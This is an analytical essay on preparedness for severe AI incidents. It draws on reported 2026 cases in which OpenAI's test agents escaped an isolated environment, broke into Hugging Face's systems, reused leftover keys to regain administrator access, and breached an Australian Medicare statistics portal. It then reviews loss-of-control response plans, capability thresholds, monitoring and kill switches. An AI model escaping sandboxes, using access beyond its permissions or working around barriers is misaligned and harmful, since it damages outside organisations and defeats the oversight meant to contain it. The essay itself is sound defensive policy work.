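Officials can write most of a plan for a severe AI incident even if they cannot agree whether its annual probability is one in 100 or one in 20,000. As with reactor accidents, the incident's reach, timing and kind of harm do not depend on that figure, and neither do the plan's triggers and chain of command. Until 2026, officials had little real experience to guide this planning. That year, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers.

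### How long it took anyone to find out

OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates for the best-known case. The company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. On 8 July the agents got around the isolation and reached the internet. They looked for answers to their test tasks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

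OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The responders closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began reaching the internet again, and later exploited a different flaw in the same service.

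OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the company's response after the attack.

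The second case took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach. (Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which is the US date, and counting from there to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

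The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI identified it | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the affected organisation | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From OpenAI's notice until staff began work on it | Already investigating | About 36 hours |
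| From OpenAI's notice until the Prime Minister's office knew | Not applicable | 9 days |

If Hugging Face had planned on a developer reporting a break-in and stopping the model responsible within a day, it would have expected help by 12 July, while the attack was still going on. Notice actually came eight days later. Hugging Face had to end the attack itself, which it did two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

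The same assumption would have failed Services Australia in a different way. For 83 days, the agency did not know about a security flaw in its portal that anyone else could also have exploited. An organisation that deletes access logs after 60 days would have lost the record of the break-in before learning of it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own.

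Planning for a delay of at most 83 days would also be a mistake. If the next case came from the same distribution as these two, and all three were independent, it would have a one in three chance of taking longer than both. The real chance is probably higher, because people can measure a delay only after finding the breach, and the longest delays belong to breaches that nobody has found yet. The two cases also aren't independent, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it started because of the Hugging Face case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that this review goes back to November 2025, so a breach from the start of that period, discovered in October 2026, would have gone unreported for about 11 months.

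A planner should therefore write a plan that works without any notice from the developer. If notice does come, it can speed up the response.

### Reach, harm, triggers and authority

Collins and colleagues gave the reach of a reactor accident in miles, but an AI agent's reach depends on which accounts, passwords and connected services it can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used an account at a second, unnamed service and a customer's application at a cloud company. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

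A developer can copy the British division into detailed and outline zones, since it can't prepare in detail with every organisation on the internet. It would make detailed arrangements with the companies whose services its agents use every day, including a named contact and an agreed way to cancel passwords. For everyone else, it would need a tested route to someone who reads messages at night. In the Australian case, the recipient could have been a national cyber security office, which heard about the breach nine days after the email.

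What to prepare outside the developer's network depends on the kind of harm. Executives at AI companies think the first large incident will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. A hospital would prepare by practising working without its computers, whether the attacker was a criminal, a government or an AI agent that had escaped from a test. Preparing for an epidemic started with AI's help would instead require laboratories and vaccines.

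Three US federal agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents on 16 October 2026, and these include a possible trigger. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules or security. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An action counts as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, so an agent that follows a hacker's hidden command has not caused a control incident.

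That distinction helps explain afterwards what went wrong, but it would make a poor trigger because responders usually don't know at the start whether someone instructed the agent. Hugging Face, for example, did not know that the attacker was an agent that OpenAI was testing. The protective action guides for radiation avoid this problem because they depend on the projected dose, whatever caused the release. An AI trigger could likewise depend on what responders can see, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

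The guidance also calls for ways to stop an agent quickly, and for leadership to be satisfied with the risk assessment before training or testing starts or resumes. On 27 June the on-call staff at OpenAI effectively needed a reason to stop the run. A plan could reverse that by letting any responder stop a run on suspicion and requiring a senior person to approve the restart. This alone would not have been enough. OpenAI closed the known routes before it restarted the tests on 7 July, so the person approving the restart would also have had to ask what else the agents might try.

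### Capability thresholds as triggers

Developers have mostly used a different kind of trigger. They commit in advance to taking particular safety measures if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to seriously help a novice make a pathogen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

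People must still judge whether the danger begins at that level of capability, whether the test would reveal it and whether the prescribed measures would work. They may also have to forecast timing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, asks developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might develop a model that passes their highest tier.

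Tests are often inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

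It was sensible here to treat the model as over the threshold while there was doubt. If the company had waited for proof, it would have gone 25 days without the stricter controls on a model that did turn out to be over the threshold. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model and the test results. But as models improve, the tests become too easy to show that any model is below the threshold. Every new model then triggers the same measures, so officials can't tell from the trigger which model deserves more attention, and they need harder tests or a higher threshold.

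Outsiders also have to trust the developer's interpretation of its own tests. Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm when one has been crossed. They add that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government that relies on a company's threshold for warning may therefore find that the company has changed what it does when the threshold is crossed.

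Thresholds tied to a model's release would also have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the published response plans propose

Several groups have proposed ways to respond to loss of control over AI. None starts from an agreed probability, and they disagree about what to prepare first.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, concentrates on detection and escalation. The researchers found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that employees have protected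 channels for reporting problems. At OpenAI a year later, staff detected suspicious activity two weeks before the attack but did not escalate it far enough, which supports this emphasis.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate three degrees of loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop:

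- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The first two differ in whether the economic damage reaches the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. By that standard, the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were probably deviations.

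Stix and colleagues consider a model's abilities and tendencies too poorly understood to plan around, so they concentrate on external factors that people control, such as where an organisation deploys the model, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A bank that gives an agent read-only access to its accounts does not need to know the probability that the agent will try to move money. The weakness of this approach is that an agent's actual access may differ from its permissions. OpenAI's agents had permission to fetch software packages, and they used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet.

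They decline to estimate the likelihood of any scenario but argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Planners can follow the advice on permissions without accepting that claim, because doing so costs little and also protects against ordinary hackers.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) build on China's existing emergency system in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, which are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a technical committee has issued response guidelines for generative AI with four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require capability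 thresholds for the first two phases. A Chinese framework written by a state-backed laboratory and a consultancy already has such thresholds, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release.

Zhang and colleagues compare preventing incidents to making buildings fire-resistant and responding to them to providing fire escapes, and they are more interested in prevention. Their proposal would help prevent an incident but offers less to someone deciding what to do during one.

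*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers that later stage. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against people. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an adversarial system, he recommends deliberate, authorised steps of increasing severity. In the most severe class, governments would shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. In both kinds of incident, responders first contain the system, then remove the threat before lifting the containment.

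The Hugging Face attack has features of both categories. Nobody at OpenAI had meant the agents to coordinate, which makes it look accidental, but the agents searched for ways around each new barrier, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two categories can overlap. Responders may not be able to tell them apart in time, so it is safer to use the automatic cut-off first and debate the category afterwards.

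His framework also does not cover detection or verification. In both 2026 cases, finding out what had happened took longer than anything else, so a planner would need to combine his response measures with the procedures that Somani and colleagues recommend.

### Choosing capabilities from a grid of scenarios

These proposals list far more preparations than any government could afford. Mengesha and colleagues, most of them at the charity Arcadia Impact, suggest using capability-based planning to choose among the preparations. They test each government capability against many scenarios without ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

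The team began with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether a human approves the consequential action. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each one. This prevents planners from filling the list with variations on one fear, as planners did with the US National Planning Scenarios.

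A capability, such as cutting off a deployed model, is a function applied to a target. For each pairing of capability and scenario, raters first judge, yes or no, whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

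A decision rule turns the scores into a ranking by counting the scenarios in which a capability passes. Mengesha and colleagues compare five:

- **No-regret**: effectiveness of at least 2, and side effects no worse than 2.
- **Decisive-only**: effectiveness of 3, and side effects no worse than 2.
- **Do-no-harm**: effectiveness of at least 2, and side effects of 1.
- **Load-bearing**: effectiveness of at least 2, and no substitute.
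- **Worst-case**: the same as load-bearing, but counting only scenarios that threaten human existence.

An invented example with two capabilities shows how the choice of rule can matter. Each cell gives effectiveness first, then side effects.

| Scenario | Lead agency on call | Power to order a model cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospitals with a downloaded model | 2, 1 | Not applicable |
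| Agents escape from one developer's test | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A model spreads across many rented data centres | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A small group makes a virus with AI's help | 2, 1 | Not applicable |

The lead agency passes in all four scenarios under the no-regret rule but in none under the decisive-only rule. The cut-off power passes in one scenario under each rule.

The pilot study found a similar pattern. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32%, the highest share. The raters thought that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they examined, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once.

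Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these results as tentative. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were members of their own team. They had wanted a large panel of experts, but a full grid would require thousands of judgements.

Some of the results may also come from how they set up the ratings. Four of the five rules use the same test of effectiveness, and only the fifth changed the order. This may weaken their suggestion that a government could act before settling its attitude to risk if the rules keep producing nearly the same order. The figure of 12 out of 13 may be high because raters counted a capability as necessary if the response would fail without other measures that depend on it, so one essential measure late in the response can make everything before it count as essential too.

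The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem of probability. The mix of scenarios still acts as a set of weights, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. As in robust decision making, the counts ignore how likely each scenario is. The grid also doesn't specify when to act, and it contains no budget, so officials would still need a break-even test before buying anything expensive.

Mengesha and colleagues are most persuasive about their cheapest recommendation, which is to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check beforehand which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part. Australia's nine-day delay supports this recommendation better than the pilot's ratings do.

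### Reporting laws, channels and exercises

By December 2026, some governments had passed laws requiring developers to report incidents, though the laws differ in their deadlines and in which events they cover. The table is based mainly on Zhang and colleagues' account.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
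| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 15 days for other critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |

The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty, Article 73, for systems it classes as high-risk. Mengesha and colleagues say this duty applies from 2 August 2026. But in July the EU had already postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty may not yet apply to much.

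A deadline of this kind can start only once the developer knows about an incident. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within five days of recording it, Australia would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September, 24 days earlier. But most of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had recorded anything. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied, because the agent had retrieved statistics and file names and nobody was in danger. A report to California would also have gone to a government outside Australia, where the damaged portal was.

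Developers should therefore be required to look for incidents as well as report them, and the report has to reach the victim. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Australia was considering mandatory reporting, and the government planned dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

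The US AI incident response practices of October 2026 are voluntary. They include notifying the government and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work.

Even fewer arrangements exist between countries. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents. A channel can help one government tell the other about an incident sooner, but it can't help with an incident that neither knows about. The two governments would also need to agree on what to report. If one reports only catastrophes and the other reports every near-miss, the first may appear to be hiding incidents.

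Governments have rarely practised any of this in public. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Britain tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but this was a general assessment. Its risk register lists AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. OpenAI says its teams also work through a range of scenarios.

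The Medicare breach would be a good basis for an exercise. The organisers could send a vague warning to a public inbox at 2.42 in the morning, as OpenAI did, and time how long the message takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

### False alarms and emergency powers

A plan that encourages people to act on suspicion will produce false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that calling minor events a loss of control could make people sceptical of real cases. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

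Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs a day, one of which is dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. On an average day it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so each alarm has about a 0.9% chance of being real. The table compares three responses, again with invented figures.

| Response | Cost | Harm averted if the alarm is real | Break-even chance that the alarm is real |
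|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test run | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Withdraw a model from all customers for a day | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Shut down a national network for a day | $10 billion | $20 billion | 50% |

An alarm from this monitor justifies a pause, even though more than 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Withdrawing the model requires further investigation first. The share of alarms that are real, 0.9%, depends on how common dangerous runs are. Alarms come every day, so a developer can measure this share by investigating them, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe that way.

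By this reasoning, the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June set their threshold for a pause too high. They had already found agents communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody intended, and stopping one test does little harm. Stopping it might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs and used a different flaw, but the staff would have had more reason to find out what the agents were doing.

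Telling another organisation about a suspected breach is also cheap. At worst, its staff waste a few days checking.

Broad emergency powers could themselves cause harm. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down power could endanger people on life support, and that losing digital networks could break supply chains. Officials would have to be very confident before giving such an order, probably when they know least. A government could also abuse powers to switch off networks or seize computing centres by declaring an AI emergency to silence its opponents. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare for concentration of power, among other threats. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by making each order expire within days unless a court or legislature renews it.

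Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power so that a shutdown would do less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown, but they might also be more willing to order an unnecessary one, which is another reason for time limits. The investment would also be useful in any long blackout, so it is easier to justify than the shutdown powers.

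### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The methods planners developed for reactors also apply to AI incidents where they depend on an accident's consequences rather than its yearly probability. But a reactor has a fixed location, so the surrounding counties know they are within reach of an accident and can put up sirens. Services Australia had no particular reason to expect a break-in by an American company's research agent, and it could not have judged its risk from its distance to OpenAI.

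A model can also exist in many copies. OpenAI began containing the incident on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version. This took nine days even though OpenAI controlled all the copies.

Even a complete shutdown may not end an incident, so responders also have to cancel the passwords and permissions that an agent has collected. Gruetzemacher compares circuit-breakers to the rapid shutdown of a reactor, known as a SCRAM. The fuel keeps producing heat after a SCRAM, and this heat melted the core at Three Mile Island. Agents can also leave keys and code behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found some from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access. Participants in a US government workshop concluded that isolating a single computer may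 not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Axios report describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. A legal order to switch off such a model would stop only the operators who chose to obey it. For openly released models, planners have to rely on protecting likely targets, and they should expect a required "kill switch" to work only on models that a company still controls.

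Finally, responders may need AI too. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model from China to help end the July attack. OpenAI has been using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An order to shut down every advanced model would stop that search and leave many defenders without their AI tools, while attackers could keep using copies they had downloaded. A reactor's emergency pumps need a power source other than the reactor. Similarly, an AI response plan should name tools that will still work after the suspect model is switched off, and responders should practise using those tools.
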